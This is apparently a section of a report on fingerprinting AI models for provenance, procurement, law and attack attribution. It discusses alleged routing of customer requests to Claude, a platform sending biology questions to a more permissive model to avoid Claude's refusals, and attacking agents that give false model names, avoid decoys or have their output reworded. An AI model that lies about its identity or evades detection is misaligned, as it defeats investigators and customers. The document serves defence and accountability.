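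## Uses in provenance, supply chains and accountability

In September 2026, Anthropic accused two Chinese companies of passing some of their customers' questions to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. Such selective routing may already have affected several hundred thousand requests. Affected customers need to know whose model is answering them and who can read their data. A government may want to keep certain models out of public contracts, and an investigator may need to identify the model behind an AI agent that attacked their network. Fingerprinting can give each of them a lead, but someone else usually has better evidence.

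### The customer whose questions went elsewhere

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period and showed the answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. The vast majority of the requests went to Claude Opus. They came through 5,380 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The accounts averaged fewer than six requests each per day, so a typical account would not have stood out by its volume.

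The charge against DeepSeek is similar, except that it allegedly checked incoming requests for signs that the user was working in a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and sent the requests of some of those users to Opus. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July and 23 million from Moonshot between May and July. These totals cover all the ways the companies allegedly collected Claude's output for training, not just forwarding customer requests.

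In one case, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company had given Kimi internal code and working login credentials from several companies, and all of it went to Anthropic.

Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to 林 (2026), *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. On September 22, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds that the regulator had summoned all seven companies Anthropic accused of copying Claude but had not decided on any penalty, and that neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek had commented publicly. The investigation shows that the regulator takes the possible leak seriously, but it doesn't confirm that the forwarding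 happened.

Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with both companies, and the accusation implies that some of their products' quality comes from Claude. Its head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its own models, and that it objects to distillation done without permission.

The published case for the forwarding relies on Anthropic's own records, not on outside tests of Kimi or DeepSeek. Account records are very good evidence that Claude received and answered certain requests. Connecting the accounts to Moonshot takes more inference, and showing that Moonshot's customers saw the answers takes still more. Anthropic says it links groups of accounts to organizations through metadata and irregular activity, and that it has high confidence in the result. But it did not publish the records, so nobody outside the company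 can check those steps. It also calls the forwarding silent, though it concedes that it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers.

### Could a customer have noticed?

Kimi's weights are public, so a customer could compare Moonshot's service with the same model hosted by another company. Whether this would have revealed the forwarding depends on what share of requests Moonshot forwarded, which Anthropic does not estimate.

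Suppose Moonshot handled 10 million requests a day. (This figure is invented.) Forwarding 30,000 a day would then be a share of 0.3%. If half of Claude's answers contain something that Kimi would almost never write, the formula for mixed models from the previous section gives

1 − (1 − 0.003/2)ᵐ = 0.95

so *m* is about 2,000. The customer would need 2,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing even one telltale answer, and one such answer would prove little. If the real Kimi produces the same telltale once in a thousand answers, those 2,000 queries would yield about two from Kimi and three from Claude. Kimi also picked up some of Claude's habits in training, so the real figures could easily be worse.

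If a company forwards only selected users' requests, sending more queries from one account may not help. Testing DeepSeek on its website would have found nothing, because the alleged forwarding affected people who used coding tools. If DeepSeek selected 5% of those users at random, a tester using the right tool would still need 59 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one was selected. A customer whose account had been selected might have needed only a short test through the same account and tool, if most of their requests went to Claude. Customers who suspect forwarding should therefore test the account they work with.

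Refusals could in principle have helped detect forwarding. In the July tests of Kimi K3, every answer about Xinjiang that got past Moonshot's filter repeated the Chinese government's position, while Western models nearly always answered freely. An uncensored answer about Xinjiang from Kimi would therefore have been a good reason to suspect forwarding.

A company that forwards requests can hold back the ones that would expose it. Anthropic found a similar case on another service, an AI platform for life scientists that reached Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent sensitive biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model because the developer wanted to spare customers Claude's refusals. The developer also had a test, meant to run before deployment, that failed if such a question reached Claude. Anyone who tried to identify the platform's main model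 from its refusals of biology questions would have been studying the competitor's model instead.

The test string that Claude used to refuse might have worked better. If a customer had added it to an ordinary coding question, Kimi should have answered normally, while a request forwarded to Claude should have failed. But the string had stopped working by May 2026, the month Anthropic's count of the Moonshot campaign begins.

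One could also put a unique, harmless phrase in many requests and ask Anthropic whether any of them arrived. Anthropic's records are better evidence than the style of an answer. However, Anthropic has no obligation to reply and may not keep the text of requests that reach it through some commercial arrangements.

Two other cases in Anthropic's account show why identifying the model isn't enough to protect a customer. Xiaomi allegedly saved conversations between its MiMo models and their users and later replayed them through Claude to create training data. The users' answers came from MiMo, as advertised, so a fingerprint test would not have detected that their data went to another company. MiniMax allegedly owns, through a shell company, a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect customers' conversations. A customer could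 confirm that the reseller served Claude without learning whether it collected their conversations.

林 recommends asking a supplier which companies process requests, when the service switches to another model, and where it keeps the data and whether it trains on them. A fingerprint can provide evidence about the first two, if the test happens to catch a switch. Checking data storage and training depends almost entirely on records that the customer can't see.

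### The public buyer and the Chinese models

In 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs consider the trend a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

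A ban like this would give government buyers a reason to check what suppliers tell them. In some cases no test is necessary. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said openly in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cursor confirmed its use of Kimi within a day of being caught. Suppliers who have a contract to lose and don't disclose their model would be more difficult to check.

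The government would have to decide what counts as a Chinese model before testing anyone. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama is an American model that a Chinese company trained further, and it refuses questions about Chinese politics much as DeepSeek's own models do. Composer 2 is built on a Chinese model, but an American company did most of its training. A test of lineage and a test of political refusals would classify each model differently, and neither test can determine which of the two the law should cover.

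Where the model runs also matters. A company that sends questions to a service in China exposes its data there. If it runs downloaded weights on its own machines in Virginia, it can keep the data in-house, but it still has to consider hidden flaws or censorship in the model. The fingerprint may be nearly identical in both cases.

Current black-box tests of whether a product descends from a particular barred model are best used for screening. SetPrint, which compares how two models' answers change when someone alters a question, detected 40% of derived models at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a government used it to test 1,000 products, of which 100 secretly descend from a barred model. It would correctly flag 40, wrongly flag nine and miss 60. If the government compared every product with ten barred models and the errors were independent, it would flag about 86 honest products instead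 of nine. No supplier should lose a contract over such a result alone, but it could help the government decide which suppliers to inspect first.

### What the law makes operators disclose

No major rule in the European Union or the United States gives ordinary users a general right to know which model a product runs on.

| Rule | What it requires | Does the user learn the model's name? |
|---|---|---|
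| EU AI Act, for vendors of general-purpose models | Documentation for companies that build on the model, including its abilities, limits and license | No, the documentation goes to the operator |
| EU AI Act, for chatbots | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | No |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems such as hiring tools | A technical file that covers any ready-made models from other companies and how the maker changed them | No, the file is for regulators |
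| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | No deceptive claims, and no omissions that would mislead a reasonable customer about something important | Only if silence would be misleading |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models | No, it covers the developers and not products built on their models |

The first rule helps operators more than their customers. It entitles a company that builds a chemistry app on GPT-5 to documentation from OpenAI, but doesn't extend that right to the students who use the app. The rule also exempts vendors of free and open-source models unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so an operator who downloads a smaller open model may have to rely on whatever the model's developer chose to publish.

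European law can also treat a modified model as a new one. Under 2025 guidelines from the European Commission, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Cursor says its training used about three times as much compute as the Kimi base. It would therefore seem to count as the provider of Composer 2 in Europe, while the House chairs list it among the users of Chinese models.

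The US rule on deception is the most useful one against a seller who names the wrong model. If a reseller advertises GPT-5 and serves another model, the FTC has to show that the claim was false or misleading and that it mattered to customers, but it doesn't have to prove which model was served. This suits fingerprinting, which is better at detecting a difference from the real GPT-5 than at identifying the substitute. An operator who never names a model is much harder to pursue, since customers may not have assumed anything about which model they were using.

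The FTC has already used a technical test in a similar case, against Workado in 2025. The company advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing had found 53%. A model's identity is harder to prove than a detector's accuracy, because a dishonest reseller could blame a failed fingerprint test on a system prompt, a compressed copy or a changed setting.

### An ingredient list for AI

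A bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, now have fields for AI models, so an operator can record a model's name, version, license and ancestors. For Composer 2, the essential entry would be one line listing Kimi K2.5 as an ancestor.

Such lists are mostly voluntary. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of many digital products to keep a list of software components. They won't have to publish it, and the requirement doesn't specifically mention AI models. A public buyer who wants a list that names AI models can require one in the contract.

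A bill of materials can list models that no test of a chatbot would find. Anthropic describes a network of dating apps in which Claude held conversations while pretending to be human, a smaller model from another company suggested replies to paid workers, and a third model made the profile pictures. Someone who questioned the chatbot could at best have identified Claude. A complete bill of materials would include all three models, but a business built on deceiving its users would probably not have supplied an accurate one.

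Fingerprinting is useful because a bill of materials is only a declaration. A buyer can check the declared model against the product's answers, or check a declared ancestor with a lineage test. The buyer can also save the product's answers when approving it and look for changes later. Richardeau and colleagues designed FLIPS so that a regulator can audit one configuration and then use its fingerprint to recognize it elsewhere without repeating the audit, provided that the operator isn't trying to fool the test.

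Open models can also be checked more simply, by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. If a bill of materials includes the hash of the weights, an inspector with access to the operator's machines can recalculate it and see whether the two match. But even slight fine-tuning produces a new hash with no visible relation to the old one. The inspector would then need a method such as REEF, which compares models' internal activity, to identify the original model.

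A regulator with legal powers can demand the weights, invoices and server logs, which are much stronger evidence than a behavioral fingerprint. The main advantage of a fingerprint is that the regulator can collect it without telling the company.

### An attacker nobody can question

The victim of an attack by an AI agent can't question the agent, so they have to rely on blind fingerprinting, which uses only the traces the agent left. Occasionally an attacker leaves more direct evidence. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek and a program called Hermes Agent from logs and configuration files the attacker had left exposed.

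Their own system, Shibboleth, is for cases where the attacker hasn't made such a mistake. It runs decoy services that seem to offer something valuable, such as passwords, but require the agent to supply information first. Sometimes the agent must say which model it is, as part of what looks like a routine procedure, and sometimes it must write a short text. The agent complies in order to get what the service offers, so the defender doesn't have to trick it into obeying hidden instructions, which newer models increasingly resist.

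The researchers measure how much a step reveals by how differently two models respond to it. If *p* and *q* are the shares of each possible response from the two models, the measure is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

The total variation distance between two models' responses is 0 if both models give each response with the same probability and 1 if their responses never overlap. For example, if a login page asks for a username, model A might enter "admin" 80% of the time and "test" 20%, while model B enters them 30% and 70% of the time. The distance is then ½ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. An investigator who considered the two models equally likely and saw one username would guess correctly (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 75% of the time. A written paragraph can vary in many more ways than a username, so it could provide far more evidence of which model produced it.

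Shibboleth identifies the model from its writing by counting short sequences in the text and using cosine similarity to compare the result with averages for known models. Using both the writing and the names that agents gave for themselves, it identified the right model out of 15 candidates 90% of the time with one decoy service and 92% with another, compared with about 7% for guessing. Shibboleth tested the writing classifier on agent software or types of task that weren't in its training data, which makes the result more convincing than a test on near-copies of that data.

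Shibboleth can also identify the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. Harnesses differ in details such as how long they wait for a slow reply. In a separate experiment with four harnesses, these differences were enough to identify the right one 92% of the time. Shibboleth makes little use of refusals, because an agent that refused to attack would leave hardly anything to study.

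The researchers also instructed six models to give a false name. The agents' declarations about themselves then became uninformative, but their writing still helped to identify them. Shibboleth's combined method accepts any declaration that looks valid and uses the writing only if there isn't one. An agent could therefore cause a wrong identification by naming another real model, so an investigator who suspects a lie should rely on the writing alone.

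Attackers can also disguise a model more thoroughly than by giving it a false name. They could have a second model reword everything the agent writes, a defense that sharply reduced LLMmap's accuracy. Some agents may avoid the decoys. One attack program recognized common decoy systems 97% of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19% of the time without that help. An attacker may also use a model that isn't among the 15 candidates, and the writing classifier would still pick the closest of them.

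Correctly identifying the model used in an attack does not identify the attacker, because thousands of people may use the same model with the same free harness. Defenders can still use the result to link attacks that share a configuration, or to test their defenses against models that attackers use. Victims can also use it to work out which vendor to contact, and a vendor with the right account records can provide far more information than a fingerprint.

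Those records can also point to the wrong person. In one group of break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the attackers stole AI access keys from a victim and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations, so the account used in those attacks belonged to the victim. If the attacker runs an open model on private machines, there may be no vendor records, and the agent's behavior may be the best evidence available.

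### Proof that doesn't depend on style

An honest operator who wants to prove which model a product uses has better options than inviting people to fingerprint it.

A vendor could use a secret key to digitally sign each answer together with the model's name, and anyone with the matching public key could check that neither had changed. This would help a company that resells Claude honestly. It would not have exposed Moonshot, which could have removed the signature before displaying the answer. Any edit by an operator, even to correct the formatting, would also break the signature. If the operator signs instead, the signature proves who made the claim, which is useful in court, but the claim may still be false.

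Contracts can go further by giving the buyer a right to audit. An auditor can read the routing code, compare the number of customer requests with the number the operator's machines processed, and look for payments to other model vendors. In the Moonshot case, checking payments to Anthropic would probably have revealed nothing, because the requests allegedly went through a network of fraudulent accounts, but comparing request counts would have been more promising. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot won't get audit rights, and those that buyers do get usually cover only the company that signed the contract. One reseller in the shadow API audit had more than 54 suppliers, and a customer would need the same rights against each of them.

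The most ambitious option is secure hardware. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text struggle when a provider swaps in a compressed copy or substitutes another model for only some requests. They discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas inside a processor that the owner of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. A check of the model could work like this:

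1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key.
2. When the service starts, the protected area calculates a hash of the software it is running, and that software checks the hash of the model's weights.
3. The chip signs the result with its key. This signed statement is known as an attestation.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with ones that the vendor has published.
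5. The customer's connection is encrypted all the way into the protected area, so the operator can't swap the answer on its way out.

Unlike a fingerprint, this method is just as reliable when two models write alike. It could tell Opus 4.5 from Opus 4.6 as easily as Claude from Llama, and it would protect every request on the connection instead of a sample.

The customer still has to trust several things. A vendor of a secret model must publish its hash, or the customer has nothing to compare with. The hash shows that the weights match a published file, but not how the vendor trained them, so a buyer worried that the model derives from a Chinese one would need other evidence. Someone must also inspect the software in the protected area, because a program could load the genuine Kimi, produce a valid attestation, and still forward some requests to Claude unless the software prevents it from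 contacting other services.

Physical attacks are another problem, because the company the customer wants to check may own the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys behind attestations from Intel and AMD processors, which would let an operator forge the proof. Renting the hardware from a large cloud company would make this harder for the operator, but the customer would then have to trust the cloud company too.
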